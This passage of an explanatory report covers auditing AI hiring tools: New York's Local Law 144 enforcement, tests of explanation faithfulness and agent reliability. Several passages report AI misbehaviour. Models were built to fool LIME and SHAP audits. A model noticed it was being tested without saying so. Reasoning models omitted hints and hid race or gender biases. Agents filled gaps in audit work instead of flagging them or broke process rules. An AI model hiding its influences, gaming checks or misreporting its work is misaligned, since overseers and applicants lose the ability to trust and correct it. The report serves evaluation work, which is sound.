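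The results show that many of the published ratios were too uncertain to support the claim that a tool met the four-fifths rule, but neither number is an estimate of how many tools are biased. The first assumption can't be true for every group at once, because the same missing people can't all be both Black and Asian. The second avoids that contradiction, but people who decline to state their race may well differ from those who state it, and Gerchick and colleagues considered the assumption unlikely to hold.

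The third row of the table shows an easy improvement. Pellworth may not know the race of the 100 applicants, but it knows how many of them it put forward. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report this number, though the law doesn't require them to. In the example, it narrows the range of possible ratios considerably, but not enough to rule out a ratio below 0.8.

### How the city enforced the law

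The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In a December 2025 audit (2024-N-6), the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective.

The department looked at 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits for employers. The department took the 32 companies from outside lists of employers that had published something, so the comparison doesn't show how many employers used a tool and published nothing.

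The department relied mostly on complaints and received very few. When state auditors made test calls to 311, the city's public helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Candidates would also struggle to recognise a violation, since an audit based on random scores looks much like any other on a careers page.

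The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route and track complaints properly, check that audits are renewed each year, and use the city's technology office to help review them. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the state auditors had identified. The last refusal is hard to defend because the state had already done much of the work of finding those potential violations.

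WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more aggressive enforcement by the department since then, with more money and staff, under Commissioner Sam Levine, who previously worked at the FTC. That enforcement covers consumer and worker protection generally, so it doesn't guarantee closer review of hiring audits. The law remained in force in August 2026, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

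### What outsiders could check, and why

Bommasani and colleagues could find the gaps only because pymetrics voluntarily gave them its data. Under the agreement, the company had 30 days to review a draft and could remove confidential information, but it couldn't change or block the findings. Few vendors have accepted terms like these. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment on the results.

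Pymetrics got the bad publicity even though it had been unusually open, and outsiders don't know what the same analysis would show for its competitors. A buyer who dropped pymetrics for a vendor with no published results might end up with larger gaps and no way to find out. The researchers worry that their paper will discourage other companies from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for independent researchers, as the EU does for very large online platforms.

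Despite their faults, New York's audits were useful to outsiders. Gerchick and colleagues could identify the random scores because an auditor had described its method, and could calculate the ranges because many auditors had reported how many applicants had no recorded race or sex. They published the combined results as an open dataset. Without the law, most of these figures would probably have stayed private. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, which drew on earlier hiring audits, argues that audits will not produce accountability on their own and need clear standards and regulators to enforce them.

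The chain doesn't have to wait for either. It can ask Pellworth for counts by job, based on the chain's own applicants and the threshold it uses, including how many applicants were of unknown race or sex and how many of those the tool put forward. It can also follow Bana's advice to let a random sample of applicants past the first stage and see how they do. For example, the chain might interview 200 randomly chosen applicants whom the tool had rejected, without telling recruiters their scores. If the recruiters judged 50 of them suitable, the chain could estimate that they would find about a quarter of all rejected applicants suitable (20% to 31%), and check whether that share was higher for some groups. Local Law 144 doesn't require audits to include anything like this.

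## Testing whether explanations are accurate

Selection rates can show the supermarket chain that Pellworth's tool puts fewer women forward for warehouse jobs, but not why it gave one particular woman a score of 48. Pellworth's assistant will supply a reason for any score a recruiter asks about. Before the chain passes that reason on to an applicant, it needs evidence that the tool actually based the score on it.

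### What vendors mean by "explainable"

A vendor that calls its product explainable may mean that it can describe how it built the system, that the system gives a reason for each output, or that the model is simple enough to read directly.

A description of how the system was built covers things like the training data, the scoring instructions and the intended use. An auditor would want it, but an applicant couldn't learn from it why she scored 48.

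A readable model needs no separate explanation. If a scorecard gives 10 points for each year of warehouse experience and 20 for a forklift licence, anyone can recalculate a score by hand. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) states that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." But a simple type of formula isn't always readable. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that nobody can follow a linear formula with hundreds of important features, even if they can see every weight.

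Pellworth's tool runs on a large language model, which nobody can read this way. The tool therefore has to give reasons for individual outputs, and those reasons can be wrong.

### Feature attribution with SHAP and LIME

Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. Two common methods, SHAP and LIME, can work by changing the input and recording how the output changes, so Pellworth could use them without seeing inside its licensed model.

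SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, starts from a base value, the average score across applicants. It then adds what is known about one applicant, a feature at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in the expected score. The order can affect the credits, so SHAP averages over every possible order. Suppose warehouse applicants score 0.50 on average (on a scale from 0 to 1), this applicant scores 0.72, and the tool uses only two features:

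| Order | Expected score at each step | Credit to experience | Credit to licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience first | 0.50, 0.58, 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Licence first | 0.50, 0.54, 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Average | | 0.13 | 0.09 |

For M features, the credit to feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. With 20 features, there are about half a million such sets for each feature, so the software usually estimates the sum from a sample of them.

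The method forces the credits to add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the base value, here 0.22, even if the individual credits are poor estimates. The matching total is therefore not evidence of accuracy, though vendors sometimes present it that way. To estimate f(S), the software has to fill in the missing features, often by assuming that features are independent of one another, so it may score impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years of experience.

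LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, takes a different route:

1. Make many altered copies of the application, for example by deleting random words.
2. Get the tool's score for each copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. Fit a simple formula with a few features to the weighted scores, and report its weights as the explanation.

The formula has to match the tool only near this one application. If the tool's behaviour is too irregular even there, no simple formula will fit. LIME can estimate how well the formula fits, and Pellworth should report that estimate.

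Even a rough attribution can reveal a serious fault that an accuracy score alone does not. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished online posts about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. In the training data, 99% of the posts containing that word were in the atheism group.

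### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what difference would have changed the decision, such as "With two years of warehouse experience instead of one, you would have reached the threshold." Applicants can act on this without knowing anything about the model. The explanation should be valid, meaning the change would alter the decision, and usually also minimal, meaning no smaller change would have been enough. An explanation that the applicant would have succeeded with a doctorate and 20 years of experience is probably valid but useless.

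Language models are bad at explaining their own decisions with counterfactuals, which are changes to the input that would change the decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on simple prediction tasks, such as judging from age and education whether someone earned over $50,000. The researchers collected each model's answer for every possible combination of inputs, so they knew exactly where its decisions changed. They then asked each model for counterfactuals and tested each one in a fresh conversation.

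OpenAI's o3, for example, always gave valid answers but overshot by an average of 16% to 50% of the full range of the data, depending on the task. When asked to change a house so that its own predicted price would rise above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the data 46% of the time. Asking the models for the smallest possible change made their answers valid less often. On the income task, their average validity fell from 97% to 36%.

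These models are old, but Pellworth doesn't need to find out whether newer ones are better, because ordinary software can edit the application, rerun the scorer and stop when the decision changes.

### A language model's account of itself

When a recruiter asks Pellworth's assistant for a reason, the assistant may just read the CV and the score and write an explanation that fits both. Reasoning models also write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may help the model reach its answer, but it can still omit something that influenced the result.

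*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that such accounts reflect genuine introspection and argues that existing faithfulness tests suit them poorly. One reason is that a model may answer differently each time, so a single run isn't enough to judge faithfulness. Pellworth should therefore ask for each explanation several times and report how often each reason appears.

### Changing the features that an explanation names

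A deletion test checks whether the features an explanation names really affect the output. Take the applicant who scored 0.72, and suppose the full tool uses 20 features. The explanation attributes her score to warehouse experience, a forklift licence and weekend availability. Pellworth replaces these with the average values for warehouse applicants and runs the tool again. As a comparison, it replaces three other features chosen at random:

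| Application | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 | |
| Three named features replaced | 0.41 | −0.31 |
| Three random features replaced | 0.69 | −0.03 |

The named features mattered about ten times as much as the random ones, which supports the explanation. If the score had fallen to only 0.68 with the named features replaced and to 0.55 with the random ones replaced, the test would have counted against the explanation. For an applicant with a low score, replacing the features that supposedly lowered it should raise the score.

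One random set is a weak comparison. There are 680 ways to choose three of the other 17 features, and Pellworth could try them all. If replacing her career break and two minor features changed the score by 0.25, the explanation would have left out something important even though it passed the original test. Pellworth also needs to repeat the exercise on a few hundred applications, because an explainer may work well for typical applicants and badly for unusual ones.

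Replacing inputs may make an application unrealistic. For example, no applicant has an average of 0.3 forklift licences, and average experience is inconsistent with a school-leaver's work history. The tool's output may then change more because the application is unrealistic than because features are missing. Pellworth can reduce this problem by using values from real applicants who are otherwise similar. It should also be wary of a good result for SHAP when the test uses average values, because SHAP calculates credits in a similar way.

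### Stability, agreement and randomised models

An explanation should stay much the same when nothing relevant has changed. Pellworth could explain 200 applications twice, then change "Jan 2021" to "January 2021" in each and explain them again, counting how often the top three reasons stay the same. LIME can fail this test even on identical inputs because it uses randomly altered copies of each input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined this source of uncertainty. Stability is necessary but not sufficient, since an assistant that told every applicant they lacked leadership experience would be perfectly stable.

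Another check is whether different explanation methods give the same reasons, which they often don't. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of data scientists said they ran into conflicting explanations in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) notes that people in that position have little evidence about which explanation to trust, if any, and proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. Agreement that a vendor has trained for seems to me weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement that arises without such training.

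*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) is an outside comparison of explanation tools, something buyers rarely get. Seven companies applied their tools to the same credit-scoring models, built on real credit records. The researchers judged whether the tools identified features that really related to the models' decisions, whether the tools agreed with one another, and whether the information helped with tasks such as telling rejected borrowers the main reasons, as US lenders must. Some tools found relevant information, but none was best at everything. A vendor that writes "we use SHAP" has therefore not shown that its explanations work for hiring.

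Explanations should also change when the model does. Researchers test this by scrambling a model's learned parameters, which makes its outputs meaningless, and running the explanation method again. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) applied this test to image classifiers and found that some methods produced much the same picture as before, so those pictures could not have depended much on what the model had learned.

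Pellworth can't scramble a model it licenses, but it can give its assistant false scores. For example, it could tell the assistant that an applicant who scored 80 had scored 35. If the assistant explains the 35 just as fluently, its reasons don't come from the scorer.

A dishonest vendor could also build a model to pass inspection, as *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed. Both methods query a model with altered inputs, which often look unlike real ones. The researchers built models that discriminated on real cases but used harmless features when they detected altered inputs, so the explanations pointed to the harmless features. Testing with realistic applications makes this deception much harder.

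### Whether people do better with explanations

An accurate explanation is of little use if recruiters can't apply it. Pellworth could show recruiters an application and its result, then ask them to predict the result for a similar application. Half the recruiters would also see the explanation. If 70% of predictions are right without the explanation and 82% are right with it, the explanation has raised accuracy by 12 percentage points out of a possible 30, or 40% of the possible improvement.

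Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this measure normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

They applied it to explanations that 18 language models gave for their own answers, using 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from real datasets on subjects such as health and employment. The gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about how that particular model reaches its answers.

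This is the best evidence in favour of self-explanations, but other AI models made the predictions, so the results may not carry over to recruiters. About 5% to 15% of explanations were also so misleading that all five predictors got the related case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2's explanation for having a car carry straight on was a preference for not intervening, but its answer changed to swerving when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

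Recruiters also need to notice when the tool is wrong, and an explanation can make that harder. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its outputs but worse at correcting its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in. Ribeiro and colleagues had more encouraging results on a different task, in which non-experts used LIME explanations to pick the classifier that would work better in the real world. Pellworth should test whether recruiters can predict its tool's outputs and whether they notice its mistakes, and should include some applications that the tool is known to misjudge.

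### Whether reasoning models state what influenced them

Researchers usually test a chain of thought by adding a hint to a question. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added hint, such as a line claiming that a professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

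In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of such hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

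Models acknowledged some kinds of hint much more often than others. They acknowledged a supposed leak from the answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time.

The measured faithfulness rate also depends on the method of measurement. When Young used a different procedure to classify the same responses, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, 59% in the 2025 study and 39% in another that Young cites. The studies used different hints and classifiers, and possibly different versions of the model. A single faithfulness rate is therefore of little use to a buyer unless the vendor also describes the test that produced it.

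Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, using a rougher keyword search. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. A related analysis, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found the hint in the reasoning but not in the answer in 55.4% of influenced cases. Recruiters who see only the assistant's answer could therefore often miss what influenced it, so the chain should ask whether Pellworth keeps the reasoning and lets an auditor read it.

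Planted hints are artificial, but *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found similar omissions in hiring decisions. The researchers had seven models decide whom to interview from 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions, changing one attribute at a time. They reported an attribute if it shifted decisions significantly and the models cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. Five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points. The models usually did not give gender or race as a reason.

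In one example from the paper's loan task, two applications were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. Its explanation for the rejection was the ratio of debt to income, and its explanation for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Each explanation seems reasonable on its own, and the inconsistency is only visible when the two are compared.

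The method misses some biases. When the researchers deliberately gave a model 40 secret biases, the method detected 85% of them. It also can't detect an attribute that nobody thought to vary, and some of the attributes it finds may be legitimate reasons.

Pellworth could run a simpler version, following the approach of *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which compares the measured effect of each factor with the effect that a model's explanations imply. Its invented results might be:

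| Fact changed in the CV | Decisions that changed | Explanations that cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse experience | 24% | 71% |
| Career break | 15% | 2% |
| Leadership experience | 1% | 38% |

The assistant often cites leadership experience, which hardly affects the decision, and almost never cites career breaks, which do affect it. An applicant who took its advice would spend her time on something that makes little difference to the outcome.

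### Looking inside the model

Some researchers examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on the model's own account. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model to turn another's internal activity into text, and a further model to reconstruct the activity from that text. During Anthropic's checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithful text, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

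In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic's monitoring already uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change of direction a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

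Lindsey also warns that written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Pellworth should therefore repeat its explanation tests if it upgrades its licensed model, even if the new model is more accurate.

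### Whether high-stakes decisions should require readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such a requirement in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). An explanation of a complex model is a simplified substitute for the model, so it must be wrong in some cases, and the person affected can't tell which. With a readable model, the stated reason is the calculation the model actually used. Rudin also argues that complex models often have little or no advantage in accuracy when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised features.

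The case against a ban is that it would sometimes reduce accuracy, which also harms people. Lundberg and Lee note that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. CVs are free text, and a short scorecard can't easily count "ran the night shift at a depot" as warehouse experience. A readable scorecard can also be unfair, since it could openly deduct 10 points for a career break and put fewer women forward. And the apartment study suggests that people don't always catch errors in a model they can read.

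Rudin's argument seems stronger for jobs where a few facts settle most decisions. Version 4.2 put forward 150 of 200 suitable warehouse applicants. If a six-line scorecard put forward 147 of the same 200, Pellworth would have little reason to use anything more complicated. For store managers, the gap might be much larger. Pellworth could also have the language model extract facts from each CV and use a scorecard to turn them into a score. Recruiters could then check the facts against the CV and the arithmetic by hand. A reasonable rule would require vendors to build a readable version and show how much worse it performs before selling a more complicated one.

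### What an explainability file should contain

The chain should ask Pellworth for a file that includes:

- the kind of explanation each person sees, and the method and settings behind it, including the group that supplies the average values
- deletion results for several hundred applications, compared with random features and broken down by job
- how often the main reasons changed on reruns and after trivial edits
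- how often two methods disagreed, and which one Pellworth then relies on and why
- what the assistant wrote when it received false scores
- the measured effect of each important factor, including signs of sex, race, age and disability, next to how often explanations cited it
- the share of counterfactuals that changed the decision when Pellworth tried them
- whether recruiters predicted and corrected the tool better with explanations
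- the accuracy of the best readable model on the same applications
- the cases where explanations failed, and what Pellworth did about them

Suppose 23 of 200 explanations failed the deletion test (11.5%, with an uncertainty range of 8% to 17%), and 17 of those 23 were for applicants with career breaks. The chain could have a recruiter write the reasons for those applicants until Pellworth fixed the fault.

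## Testing whether a system behaves predictably

Even an accurate explanation covers only a decision that Pellworth's tool has already made. Before relying on the tool, the supermarket chain also needs to know which cases the tool will get wrong, how bad the mistakes will be and whether it will behave the same way next month.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Suppose Pellworth is developing an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, to arrange job interviews by reading recruiters' calendars, emailing applicants and booking rooms. Pellworth has two prototypes that each succeed on 90% of attempts. One has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the task. The other always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

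| | Fails at random | Always fails on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on one attempt | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of at least one success in eight attempts at a task | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Chance of eight successes in eight attempts at a task | 43% (0.9⁸) | 90% |

Recruiters could learn which interviews to book themselves if the system always fails on the same ones, but they would have to check every booking if it fails at random.

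Random failures do have an advantage, because a second attempt usually works if someone notices the problem. Repeated failures can also be unfair, because they can harm the same people every time. For example, the agent might always fail when an applicant asks for a sign-language interpreter.

How much predictability matters depends on whether someone checks the system's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

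### Repeating the same task

A single run shows whether an agent was right but not whether it is consistent, as *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) notes about clinical agents. Researchers therefore repeat each task and estimate pass^k, the chance that k attempts all succeed. If c of n runs succeeded:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successful ones. An agent that succeeds in five of six runs of a task has a pass^4 of 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. The evaluator then averages the results over all tasks. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, gives the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so a vendor can quote a high pass@8 for a system that fails most of the time.

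*Beyond pass@1* (2026) credits pass^k to the 2024 benchmark τ-bench, on which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at retail tasks but succeeded in all eight attempts only 25% of the time. Current models show the same pattern on harder work. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) had 11 models complete 45 audit workpapers eight times each. In 69% of attempts, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, met every criterion the graders checked, but it did so all eight times on only 44% of the workpapers.

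If each workpaper had carried the same 69% chance, only about 5% would have passed all eight times. Most of the failures must therefore have come from particular workpapers. This helps an audit firm somewhat, because it could learn which workpapers to check, but it would still have to check more than half of them.

The most capable model may not be the most consistent. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) had models attempt 100 programming tasks five times each. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks but all five times on only 9. The figures for GPT-6 Astra were 36 and 15. A buyer that can test several attempts and keep the best might prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while one that needs the first attempt to work might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

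Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. They found that accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Where possible, the researchers used the setting that removes deliberate randomness from a model's answers, but the answers still varied for reasons such as how busy the servers were.

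The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. It is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed. An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to any task whose runs didn't all end the same way, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, so scores from before and after the correction aren't comparable. In the corrected table, the agent with the best overall reliability ranks fourth for accuracy.

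A simple count is probably more useful to a buyer than any of these scores. *Bank-World* (2026) reports how many of its 25 banking tasks a model completed in all, some or none of eight attempts. In one setting, one model completed 8 tasks in every attempt, 12 in only some and 5 in none.

Pellworth could do the same with its CV scorer. Suppose it runs 1,000 applications eight times each, and the scorer puts 60 of them forward on some runs but not others. If 52 of those 60 have average scores within three points of the threshold, the chain can have a recruiter read every application in that range. The other 940 decisions are consistent but could still be wrong, for example if the tool marks down every career break.

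### Rewording and unfamiliar inputs

Real users don't repeat a request word for word. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The researchers ran each question six times and estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions correctly four times each:

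| Model | Correct on a single attempt | Correct on all 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Small differences in accuracy become large when every attempt has to succeed. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Success on one version was also weak evidence of success on the others. Gemini 4 Carbon's 80.5% is close to the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four versions were unrelated.

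These figures don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong. About three quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, but Pellworth's tool mostly reads text, on which the leading models did better.

Rabanser and colleagues measured the effect of rewording by dividing accuracy on paraphrased instructions by accuracy on the originals. Most models performed well despite technical faults, such as a tool that failed to respond, but many were still sensitive to paraphrasing. However, this ratio can hide changes in individual results. If rewording makes ten tasks fail and ten others succeed, the ratio is still 1. Pellworth should instead count how many individual decisions change when it rewords a job advert, and compare that with the number that change when it reruns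 the original.

Unfamiliar material is a harder test. Four models scored within 0.9 points of one another on an existing programming benchmark, but their scores spanned 34.8 points on *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, which uses codebases chosen to be new to them. The two tests also differ in scoring and tools, so unfamiliarity may not fully explain the wider spread.

Models can also treat an unusual case as a common one. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues analysed, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of accounting for the changed detail. Pellworth's tool might give credit for a forklift licence when the job is advertised as involving no driving. To find such problems, Pellworth could keep some jobs, customers and CV formats out of development and report the results for those separately.

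### Whether stated confidence matches results

If a system can signal when it is likely to be wrong, people can check those cases. If Pellworth's assistant answers 100 questions about applicants, states 90% confidence each time and gets 70 right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Expected calibration error extends this to answers with different levels of confidence. The tester sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence and calculates:

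expected calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group × |share correct − average confidence|)

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures. In the example, the Brier score is (70 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.9²) ÷ 100, or 0.25.

The table compares this with two other ways in which the assistant could have stated its confidence in the same 100 answers:

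| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 100 answers | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 70% for all 100 answers | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% for 50 answers (45 right) and 50% for the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 |

An assistant that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but recruiters can't tell which answers to check. With the mixed confidence levels, they could find 25 of the 30 mistakes by checking the 50 doubtful answers. The Brier score reflects this improvement, but the calibration error doesn't.

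Researchers use "discrimination" to mean how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They measure it by pairing each success with each failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but that discrimination had improved on only one of their two benchmarks. In Princeton University's results, GPT-5.2, an older model, scored 0.567 for discrimination on airline customer service tasks, where guessing would score 0.5. Confidence figures like these would be little help to a recruiter deciding what to check.

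### Willingness to say "I don't know"

Sometimes a system should decline to answer. Many tests discourage this by scoring a wrong answer no lower than a blank one. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argued that such grading gives models and their developers an incentive to attempt every question. Its AA-Omniscience test awards points for correct answers, deducts them for wrong ones and gives zero for declining.

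The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as:

incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator excludes every question the model answered correctly, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a fully correct one.

In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm's results page lists 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, which suggests that the rate depends on the effort setting as well as the model.

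A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong. These two invented models each receive 1,000 questions:

| | Knows more, guesses often | Knows less, guesses rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 400 |
| Incorrect | 118 | 120 |
| Not attempted | 82 | 480 |
| Hallucination rate | 59% | 20% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 11.8% | 12.0% |

Both give about the same number of wrong answers. Journalists have confused the two shares. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* described the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then reported 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for the same model. Those can't both be shares of all answers, because they add up to more than 100%.

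A very low rate isn't necessarily good either, because a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out. The results may also not apply to Pellworth's assistant, because *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests models' recall without search tools or documents, while the assistant is given the CV.

Models can fill gaps even when they have documents to work from. Auditors who reviewed the workpapers in Huang and colleagues' study found that agents tended not to leave items open. When the information for a procedure was missing, some agents used whatever else was available instead of noting that they couldn't carry out the procedure.

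Pellworth could ask its assistant 200 questions that can be answered from the CVs and 200 that can't, such as whether an applicant has a food hygiene certificate when the CV doesn't mention one. It should report both error rates. If the assistant guesses on 30 of the unanswerable questions (15%) and declines to answer 8 of the answerable ones (4%), the chain can judge whether that balance suits its recruiters.

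### How serious the failures are

A failure rate counts every mistake equally. Suppose one version of the interview agent books the wrong room in 2% of cases, and another fails in only one case in 1,000, but does so by sending rejection letters to everyone on the shortlist. The chain would probably prefer the first version, even though it fails more often. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) says it is common for most of an agent's failures to be harmless and a few to be catastrophic.

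Rabanser and colleagues weight violations of an agent's rules at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to severity. They keep the result out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster. The weights also seem too close together for some uses, since the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. Pellworth should report the number of failures at each severity level and describe every serious one.

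An agent can also reach the right result in an unacceptable way. *BizAgentBench* (2026) checks separately whether an agent achieved its goal, followed the required process and left protected things alone. Claude Opus 5 broke a process or protection rule in 2 of 50 runs, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B broke one in 125 of 150. If Pellworth's agent booked the right interview after opening a recruiter's private medical appointments, a test that checked only the booking would count the run as a success.

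Testing can't rule out rare disasters, since even 300 runs without a failure are compatible with a 1% failure rate. Pellworth should therefore also limit what the agent can do, for example by requiring a recruiter's approval before it emails more than ten people.

### How a model update can make a test record obsolete

Pellworth reaches its licensed model over the internet, so the developer can change it without Pellworth installing anything. Whether this happens depends partly on the name Pellworth's software uses to request the model. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) distinguishes a moving alias, such as "gpt-4o", from a fixed version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". The developer can point an alias at a newer model at any time.

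Suppose Pellworth uses an alias, and in July the developer replaces the model behind it. The new model is better on most benchmarks and ranks applicants in nearly the same order, but gives everyone slightly lower scores. Pellworth's threshold stays the same, so fewer people pass it:

| Warehouse applicants | Put forward in May | Same applicants, rescored in July |
|---|---|---|
| Women (412) | 124 (30%) | 82 (20%) |
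| Men (530) | 212 (40%) | 170 (32%) |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The women's ratio falls further because more women had scored just above the threshold. Pellworth still calls the product version 4.2. Its May test record is accurate for the product as it was in May but no longer describes the product on sale, and Pellworth has done nothing that would prompt a retest.

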